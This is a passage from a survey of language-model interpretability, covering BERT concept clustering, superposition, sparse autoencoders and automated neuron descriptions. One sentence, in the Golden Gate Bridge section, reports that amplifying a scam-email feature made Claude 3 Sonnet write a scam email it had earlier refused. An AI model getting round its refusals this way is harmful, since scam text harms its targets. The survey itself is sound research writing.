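More recent designs differ mainly in where the concepts come from and where they sit in the network. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* argues that training without labelled concepts, as is done for some image models, makes the concept scores less reliable. The classifier in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns its own concept dimensions at several transformer layers, instead of using a prepared list at a single stage near the output. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the concepts beforehand, but they do have to work out what each dimension means.

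### Clustering BERT's activations

Choosing concepts in advance also limits what researchers can find. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that studies based on traditional linguistic categories give a narrow view of what a model has learned, and that choosing the categories introduces human bias. Some members of this group had earlier developed the neuron rankings based on part-of-speech labels. In this paper, the group started from the activations and named the concepts at the end.

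The researchers ran 250,000 sentences of news through a 12-layer BERT and kept the activation vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences. They left out function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. The clustering program started with every vector in its own cluster. At each step, it merged the two clusters whose union added the least to the total spread within clusters, measured by squared distance, until 1,000 clusters remained. This procedure needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so the researchers limited how many they used.

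Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen word clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful and created 174 labels, of which 152 described meaning rather than grammar or spelling. Their agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful scored 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many of the clusters were finer than any standard category. A part-of-speech tagger gives all numbers the same tag, but BERT's activations separated decimals in percentages ("9.6%") from decimals in amounts of money ("9.6 billion Euros"). The two clusters were neighbours in the hierarchy, so merging them produced a general cluster of decimals. Other clusters contained places in Germany, baseball players, or animals grouped by whether they live on land, live in the sea or fly.

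Some clusters suggested bias. One cluster contained words for female relatives, such as "Granny" and "Aunt", alongside "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where the sentence did not indicate anyone's sex. Another grouped personal names by ethnic background. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a model for assessing loan applications should not use such a grouping.

The researchers counted a cluster as matching an existing category if at least 90% of its words had the same tag. Fine-grained parts of speech matched 30% of the 1,000 clusters and capitalisation patterns matched 23%, while each of the other categories matched 10% or fewer. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the matches rose to 50%. Some of the remaining clusters combined known categories, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others, such as a cluster of compound words,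 made sense but fitted no category on the list, and a few made no sense to the annotators.

These results show that a list of linguistic categories misses much of the structure in BERT's activations. The 87% figure is harder to interpret, because people are good at finding something in common among a few dozen words and the study did not include random groups of words for comparison. Leaving out common words probably also increased the share of clusters made of names and other rare words, which are easy to label. Clustering, like probing, shows which distinctions a layer contains but not which ones affect the output.

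### Using clusters to explain a prediction

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used these clusters to explain individual predictions. A word-importance score may show that "trump" mattered in a sentence, but the word can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. The cluster that contains the word's activation shows which of these uses the model has represented. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution, has four steps:

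1. A program clusters the model's activations on the training data.
2. For a new text, a gradient-based method scores the words and keeps the most important ones, up to half of the total importance.
3. A classifier assigns each remaining word's activation to one of the clusters.
4. ChatGPT receives the text and examples from the cluster, and writes a short summary of what they have in common.

Four people rated the explanations of 50 predictions. By their average ratings, the cluster helped people understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's summary helped in 17, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4. The summary helped with 16 of the 28 correct predictions but only 1 of the 22 wrong ones. Yu and colleagues withheld the model's prediction from ChatGPT because, when they included it, ChatGPT wrote an explanation connecting the text, the cluster and the label whether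 or not the label was right.

To test faithfulness, the average of the activations in the most important cluster was subtracted from the vector that RoBERTa uses for its final decision. This changed the predicted label in 44% of cases for film-review sentiment, 46% for toxic comments and 9% for natural language inference. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed fewer than 1% of the labels in each task.

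This is a large difference, but the random control is weak. In 95% of the clusters in the sentiment model's last layer, almost all the text came from reviews with the same label, positive or negative. The average of such a cluster largely represents the label, so it isn't surprising that subtracting it changes the predicted label. The test doesn't show whether a cluster's more specific theme, such as praise for the acting, mattered. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same label would have been a better control.

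### Measuring readability and faithfulness

Human ratings are slow, and a model may have thousands of candidate concepts. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for automatic measures that work for any kind of concept. They treat each concept as a virtual neuron, a function that takes a layer's activations h and returns a number measuring how strongly the concept is present. For TCAV, this number is h · v plus a constant. For a single neuron, it is the neuron's own activation, and for a sparse autoencoder feature, the autoencoder computes it.

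To test faithfulness, they change the concept and measure how the model's output changes. One version removes the concept's direction v from the activations, as in amnesic probing, and another adds a very small amount of v, as in TCAV. The change can be measured in the predicted word's score, the prediction error or the whole probability distribution.

For readability, Li and colleagues collect the tokens that activate a concept most and the surrounding words that contribute most to those activations. They then turn the words into embeddings and average the similarity between pairs:

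similarity of two words = (e₁ · e₂) ÷ (length of e₁ × length of e₂)

A concept that responds to "north", "west" and "eastern" would score high, and one that responds to "gap", "maybe" and "True" would score low. The same formula also scores the output side, using the tokens that become most likely when the concept is strongly active.

Three people rated the readability of the same concepts, and their rankings agreed well (Kendall's τ between 0.72 and 0.81). On the input side, the automatic measure agreed with people about as well as a score based on GPT-4 did (τ of 0.56 and 0.54, respectively). On the output side, GPT-4's score had almost no relation to the human ratings (0.09). It also varied too much between repeated runs and cost about a dollar per concept. The automatic measure relies on similarity, so it could give a low score to a concept that people can easily describe. For example,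 Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of words that come first in a sentence, and such words need not have similar meanings.

The measures of readability and faithfulness were weakly correlated, with correlations between 0 and 0.3. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people's judgement of an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful. A concept can be easy or hard to describe whether its effect on the output is large or small.

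Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of concept in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A TCAV vector scored highest on readability and faithfulness, followed by sparse autoencoder features and then single neurons. But the TCAV result came from one concept, harmful questions, which the researchers chose and defined with labelled examples. The other two results were averages over 100 randomly selected features or neurons, including many that nobody would have chosen to present.

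## Mixed neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each activation vector to a single group, but one vector may represent several concepts at once. At the word "lobster" in "Excellent lobster and decor", a model might represent seafood, praise and restaurants together. Since 2022 many researchers have assumed that a model has its own concepts, that each one corresponds to a direction, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of a few of these directions. If the directions overlap, researchers can't read the concepts off individual neurons and need a procedure to separate them before naming them.

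### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers).

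A high activation of this polysemantic neuron could mean Korean or a citation, and switching the neuron off disturbs the model's handling of both.

### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained such neurons as a result of superposition. A 500-dimensional space can hold at most 500 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network could give each feature one of these. When one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it then look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs.

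To see whether training would produce such an arrangement, they built a very small network:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of artificial features. Each is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ expands them back to the original length. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training adjusts W and the constants b to make the output x′ match x, with more weight on errors in important features.

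Suppose that the network must store three features in two numbers. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1, and the product of any two is −0.5. With b at zero, the network gives these results:

| Features set to 1 | Stored vector | Readout before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
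| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each comes out at half its true value, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

The network could instead give two features a perpendicular direction each and ignore the third. It would then make an error of 1 whenever the third feature was active. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the average errors are:

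overlapping directions: 3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3

third feature ignored: p

At p = 0.5, the overlapping arrangement has a slightly higher error, 0.56 against 0.50. At p = 0.05, its error is about 13 times lower, 0.004 against 0.05, because two features are rarely active together.

The trained networks behaved the same way. When features were often active, the network stored only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions. As features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With five equally important sparse features in two dimensions, the directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because nothing removed the interference.

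Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

share of a dimension = (length of wᵢ)² ÷ Σ (ûᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the feature's direction, ûᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i. In the triangle, each feature's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In a trained network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few values, such as 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons.

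This proves that superposition can arise in training, in a network whose true features are known, but it doesn't show whether the same happens in language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks, and they suspect that some of the geometry is specific to the toy model. Most of their experiments used independent features, while in real text many features occur together. Some researchers have since argued that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

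Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train transformers without superposition, in some cases allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but still got mixed neurons. They looked instead for a way to separate the features after training.

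### How a sparse autoencoder works

Separating them means recovering a long list of features from a shorter list of numbers, which many different feature values could produce. In the triangle example, the stored vector (1, 0) fits feature values of 1, 0 and 0, but also 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3, 2 and 2, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. If we know that few features are active at a time, 1, 0 and 0 is the natural choice. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reasoned that superposition is only useful when features are sparse, so sparsity should also make it possible to find them. Mathematicians call this task sparse dictionary learning.

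A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary from millions or billions of recorded activation vectors. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features:

activation of feature i: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

reconstruction: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vectors d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on are the dictionary. Each has length 1 and is the direction of one feature. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to minimise

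loss = (length of x − x̂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

With only the reconstruction term, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every token, in combinations that a reader couldn't interpret. The sparsity term penalizes all activation, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from few features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but discards more of the vector. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If x − b is exactly the direction d₁, the loss is (1 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, f₁ is 0.9 instead of 1.

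Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty by keeping only the k largest feature activations for each token and setting the rest to zero. This design, called TopK, reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The team used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

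Stronger algorithms for dictionary learning exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried they might recover features that the language model could not access. A sparse autoencoder resembles a feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is. Neither term of the loss measures whether people can understand a feature or whether the feature affects the model's predictions, so researchers have to test both afterwards.

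### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they concentrated on a dictionary with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They found no corresponding neuron. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was a small part of that mixture.

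The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To assess typical features, they had one person score features and neurons on how clear and consistent their apparent meaning was, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The annotator saw examples from the whole range of activation, which guards against the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues had found when people look only at a neuron's strongest examples.

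The difference is very large, but the annotator was one of the paper's authors and scored only 162 features and neurons, so the result does not show whether other people would agree. A language model given descriptions of features and neurons also predicted the features' behaviour better than the neurons'.

Two controls give better evidence of where the features come from. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary, they found many features for single tokens but could make little sense of the others, so the clear features depended on what the transformer had learned, not just on patterns in the text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

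Cunningham and colleagues independently studied two deeper models, which Feldhus and Kopf identify as Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The study's results made it less likely that readable features occur only in one-layer transformers.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were never active.

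One feature in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages. It also fires on a photograph of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic reported that the altered model mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any question. Strengthening a feature that fires on scam emails made the model write a scam email it had previously refused to write.

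The bridge feature's name fits its strong activations better than its weak ones, which also occur on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. The Arabic feature had the same problem at low activation. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the output more. This reasoning is straightforward for a one-layer model but less certain for a deep one.

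As with steered neurons, these results don't show that the model needs the feature at ordinary values. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Some learned features responded strongly to one particular name. Ablating such a feature lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73. With 15 of these features ablated at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the sentences. The features contributed to the answer, but the model could also get it from other parts of the activation. The study was small and covered one task in an old model, so it gives a reason not to infer a feature's importance from its selectivity, but little evidence of how common the problem is.

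### Linking features into graphs

A list of active features does not explain how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a related kind of network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph whose arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output:

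strength of an arrow = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

An 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed into features for producing each word's first letter in the right position, and these fed into features for producing "DAG". A graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the weak ones. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

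Replacing all the feed-forward layers with transcoder features changed the 18-layer model's most likely next token on half of the test prompts, which did not include easy ones. To correct for these errors, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each activation back as an unexplained "error" node, and they check the graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why attention moves it.

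Each graph covers one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) write that explaining the whole model is harder because superposition also creates useless connections between features. They say that avoiding these connections was their group's main reason for working one prompt at a time. Anthropic has released software for making such graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

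### What the reconstruction loses

One way to test how well features capture what a layer computes is to replace the layer's activations with reconstructions from those features. The model's predictions are always at least slightly worse afterward. In the one-layer model, using reconstructions from 4,096 features raised the prediction loss by 21% as much as switching off the feed-forward layer did. With 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty, the figure was 5.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading the remaining 79% or 94.5% as the share of the layer that they understood, because some of the features were not fully interpretable and each further gain may need ever more features.

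Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activation. The other half contained fewer features that a larger dictionary might learn than the predictable half did, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. It also accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions, so it was not harmless noise. This suggests that larger dictionaries of the same kind will still miss part of the activation.

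Another response is to change the training goal. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output rather than only to reconstruct its activations. They wanted the features to capture what affects the model's predictions rather than whatever varies most in its activations.

The usual measure of reconstruction can also be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. The cause is a few enormous values that early feed-forward layers write into the residual stream. These values help to control attention and mostly do not depend on the text. If w is the share of variance along this direction, then:

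total unexplained share = w × (share unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained elsewhere)

An autoencoder reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w was about 0.0011, and the autoencoders missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. The total unexplained share was therefore about 0.0011 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004, which researchers would normally report as 99.96% of variance explained.

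Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active features, replacing activations with their reconstructions then harmed the model's predictions up to 44% less. The error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. The problem is milder in many published dictionaries because their developers rescaled activations or left out extreme ones. In Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5% higher than the reported error, while in Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the reported error.

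Reconstruction error, even when measured accurately, does not identify which information was lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and number of active features while each preserves information that the other loses. A dictionary with low average error may therefore have lost the distinction that a researcher wants to study.

### Features that split and absorb

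Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and that number affects which features appear. In the dictionary with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 features, they found three: one fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 features, they found many more base64 features. When one feature divides into several like this, they call it feature splitting.

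They consider feature splitting mostly harmless. They think the model has clusters of similar features, which a small dictionary summarises and a larger one separates into individual features. The split features also affected predictions differently. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset". On this view, dictionary size sets the level of detail, and there is no single correct number of features.

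Absorption is harder to defend. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". We would expect both to fire on "lion". If their directions are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder can reduce this penalty by tilting the "lion" direction halfway towards the L direction and leaving the L feature off. A single activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 then rebuilds the same vector, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The L feature now appears to detect words that start with L but doesn't fire on "lion", and someone using it as a detector would not discover this from its strongest examples.

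Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for both effects in Gemma Scope by testing features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For L, a probe with two features did much better than a probe with one, which indicates splitting. For N, the second feature hardly helped. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. This is a problem for the method because researchers make dictionaries larger to find more concepts and sparser to make them readable.

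One proposed remedy orders the dictionary's features during training, so that the first features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves and later ones add detail. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and say it makes features more consistent. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who showed that features vary with dictionary size and concluded that features are not the basic units of a model. A second autoencoder can break the first one's features into more specific ones, so a feature that looks basic in one dictionary may be a combination of several in another.

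### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If a model has a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its counterpart, where 1 means identical. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000 features.

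Features without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but doesn't completely list what the model uses. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of features were shared in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the λ penalty, both of which make agreement more likely. In the new experiments, too, larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and TopK dictionaries shared fewer than those trained with the penalty.

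Gerasimov and colleagues give a partial defence. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the runs or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words. Individually they varied between runs, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space every time.

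Delisle and Tan's results seem to contradict this. In five of their models, including GPT-2, the 50 features whose removal did the most damage were the least likely to reappear in another run. On average, 47 of GPT-2's top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The enormous values in the residual stream explain why. Suppose an autoencoder has to rebuild the vector (10, 0). It can use the direction (1, 0) with an activation of 10, or the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activations of 8.33 each, so that their sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the two features leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), so each looks vital to the model. Yet another run might have used different directions.

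TopK limits only the number of active features, so it allows both solutions. A penalty on the size of activations favours the single direction, which incurs a penalty of 10 rather than 16.7. With this penalty added, 94.9% of GPT-2's top 50 features reappeared, up from 6.4%. This fits Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that penalised dictionaries were more stable. Removing the dominant direction before training also worked, and 73 to 99.5% of the top features reappeared in the affected models. The conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues is therefore mostly confined to the top-ranked features. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more stable.

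The correction had a smaller effect on whole dictionaries, where only 44 to 68% of features were shared. It also did not make the features a reliable way to change a model's output. In one test, the researchers tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of its most important features. Before the correction, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Afterwards, it worked in 2 to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the form of the correction. In Gemma-2-2B, which did not have the problem, it worked in about 64% of cases with or without the correction.

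Other researchers have tried to make whole dictionaries more stable. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, which tie each direction to examples from the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to the runs' shared starting point and to how stability was measured. It argues that results count as evidence of stability only if dictionaries that start out different become more alike during training. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to ordinary autoencoders learning the encoder and decoder separately, and reports that its method brings dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B closer together throughout training.

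Such methods may have a limit. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that some concepts occupy several dimensions, so more than one set of directions describes them equally well. Days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle in a plane. Two dictionaries could then use different directions to describe that plane and both be correct. A label on one feature would describe a direction that depended on the training run, so it would be better to label the plane as a whole.

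## Explanations written by language models

A dictionary of learned features is only a list of directions until someone works out what each feature responds to. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert needed about 3.6 minutes to describe one neuron. At that rate, one person would need about a thousand working years to describe the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

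Language models can do this work much faster, and their descriptions, unlike probes and concept activation vectors, are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. A sentence can express a pattern that nobody listed in advance, such as "the word 'stop', but only after 'don't' or 'won't'". Some researchers use language models to describe a unit, such as a neuron or a feature, by summarising its behaviour over many texts. Others use them to describe a single activation vector and so learn what a model represents at one point in one text.

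### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

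1. A program runs GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and records every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, GPT-4 receives the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
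4. The program computes the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the simulation score.

Each prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives to each. If it gives 10 a probability of 70% and 0 a probability of 30%, the predicted activation is 7. The score is then:

score = Σ (true − mean true)(predicted − mean predicted) ÷ √[Σ (true − mean true)² × Σ (predicted − mean predicted)²]

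Suppose a neuron's true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2, so the score is 60 ÷ √(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97. The predictions miss the neuron's response to the last token, but the score is still nearly perfect because the strong response to the third token contributes 48 of the 60 in the numerator.

Even with this lenient measure, most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported in its announcement that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. More capable models also wrote better descriptions, but GPT-4's were still worse than people's.

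A score may be low because GPT-4 missed a pattern, because the neuron responds to too many things for a short description, or because the description is good but the predictions are poor. Bills and colleagues could separate these causes only for "neuron puzzles", activation patterns they had made by hand to match a known description. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score might reflect the predicting model's own skill at recognising patterns rather than a good description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident.

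The simulation score also depends on the choice of test excerpts. The research group EleutherAI points out that the score favours descriptions that are too broad, and gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test has 100 tokens, ten of which are "stop", and every activation is either 0 or 10. The description "the word 'stop'" leads to a prediction of 10 for each "stop" and 0 for every other token. If the feature fires on nine of the ten "stop" tokens, the score is 0.94, but if it fires on only one, the score is 0.30. A test made mostly of excerpts where the feature fires most strongly resembles the first case, while ordinary text is closer to the second.

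### Better descriptions and cheaper tests

Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 each token and its activation on a separate line. Lee and colleagues instead used the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With this format, the average score of GPT-3.5's descriptions rose from 0.17 to 0.21, but the score of GPT-4's descriptions did not change significantly. The original format therefore seems to have been a problem mainly for the weaker model.

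Choi and colleagues improved the descriptions mostly by generating many and keeping the best. They used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 458,752 neurons. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, whose strongest excerpts include capitalised English, Russian and Italian, five of the candidate descriptions were, in shortened form:

| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
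| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| specific technical or context-dependent words | 0.04 |
| terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

Choi and colleagues scored 25 candidate descriptions for every neuron, because a single description could easily have been a bad one. A large general-purpose model would have been too slow for this, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly from a description. They also trained the model that wrote the descriptions on examples that had scored well. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

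Llama's gated neurons can have negative activations, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative. The excerpts with one neuron's most positive activations mention the east coast and the Eastern Sierra, while those with its most negative activations mention Portland and Puget Sound. A description based only on the highest activations would have missed the second group.

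On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The comparison favoured the automated method, which kept the best of 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. The scoring model had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a general-purpose model, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Because the scores depend so much on the scoring model, the 0.61 cannot be compared directly with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL.

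*NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to revise neuron descriptions, argues that picking the best of many samples still produces a single vague summary for a neuron with several meanings.

Simulation is expensive because it requires a predicted activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with yes-or-no questions, since a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly every token. In the detection test, a language model reads a description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The table gives the estimated cost of testing descriptions on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

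| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| detection | 17,000 | $588 |
| fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 |
| simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 |

The two new tests, fuzzing and detection, take less compute than simulation, and their scores matched human ratings about as well. Across 81 descriptions that people had rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection also catch different errors. The description "the word 'stop'" could pass fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in passages where the feature fires. It would do worse on detection, because "stop" also appears in passages where the feature doesn't fire.

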